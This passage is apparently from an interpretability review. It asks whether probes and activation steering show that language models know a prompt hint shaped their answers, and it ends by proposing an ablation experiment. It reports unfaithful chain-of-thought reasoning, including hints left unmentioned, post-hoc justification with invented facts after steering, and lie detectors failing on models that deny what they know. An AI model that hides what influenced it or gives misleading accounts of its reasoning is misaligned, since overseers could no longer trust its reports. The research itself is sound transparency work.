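Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, interviewed participants and identified 50 who knew which signals preceded a loud noise and 31 who did not. The two groups' brain responses differed. As with skin conductance, the researchers could link the recordings to awareness only because they had tested awareness separately.

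Probes need the same kind of check, but neither Mirtaheri and Belkin nor Hong and colleagues asked their models a follow-up question about the hint. If they had, they could have compared the probe's accuracy on answers where the model later recognised the hint's effect with its accuracy on the other answers. If the two were equal, the probe would be detecting the influence whether or not the model could report it.

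A probe is harder to interpret than skin conductance in one respect. Skin conductance is a single quantity whose meaning doesn't depend on the experimenter's labels. Researchers fit a probe to their labels using thousands of numbers, and the probe will use anything that correlates with those labels, including question difficulty. This may also be why detectors trained to recognise lies can fail on a model that has learned to deny something it knows.

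### What interventions on activations add

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can change the activations and see how the output changes. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. If the direction matters, the output should change more than when they add a random direction of the same size.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models answering two-option questions. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe on their activations could predict their final answers with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. It did worse on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped the models more. Adding the probe's direction to the activations during the reasoning changed more answers than adding random directions did. Random directions also changed some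 answers, at a rate that tended towards 50%, as would be expected if the models were guessing.

The steered models often justified their new answers with invented facts. One model that had previously reasoned from a true premise wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Nisbett and Wilson described something similar in people. A steered model also can't find the influence by rereading the prompt, because the influence isn't there. Cox and colleagues did not ask the models what had influenced them, but asking after steering would be a good way to test whether the models were aware of the effect.

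Nguyen and colleagues used steering to make models mention hints. Their largest success was with Gemma-3 12B on questions from academic subjects:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 32% | 35% |
| Reasoning mentioned the hint | 62% | 89% |
| No mention, among answers that matched the hint | 31% | 5% |

The model followed hints about as often as before but left far fewer of them unmentioned. So information about the hint must have been available to its written reasoning in most of the cases where it hadn't mentioned the hint. The result is limited to one model and mainly to one set of questions. On difficult science questions, steering raised the same model's mentions only from 47% to 54%, and the two smaller models barely changed.

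Steering towards mentioning hints may work like an instruction to look for them. One of the directions came from a sentence in which the model says it will consider the hints in the problem, and that direction worked about as well as the others. The steered model may have found a hint that it would otherwise have passed over. The judge checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and the researchers included answers that the hint had not changed. The experiment is evidence that Gemma could report the hint, but not that it knew the hint's effect on its answers.

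Testing for knowledge of the effect would take a more specific intervention. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates answers a hint changed from answers it did not, with the two groups matched for question difficulty and number of correct answers. They could then remove that direction just before the model answers a follow-up question about the hint's influence. If the model could still describe the hint but could no longer tell whether it had mattered, and removing a random direction did not have the same result, that would be good evidence that the model had represented the hint's effect and used that representation in its report. If its reports stayed the same, they did not depend on the direction that was removed.
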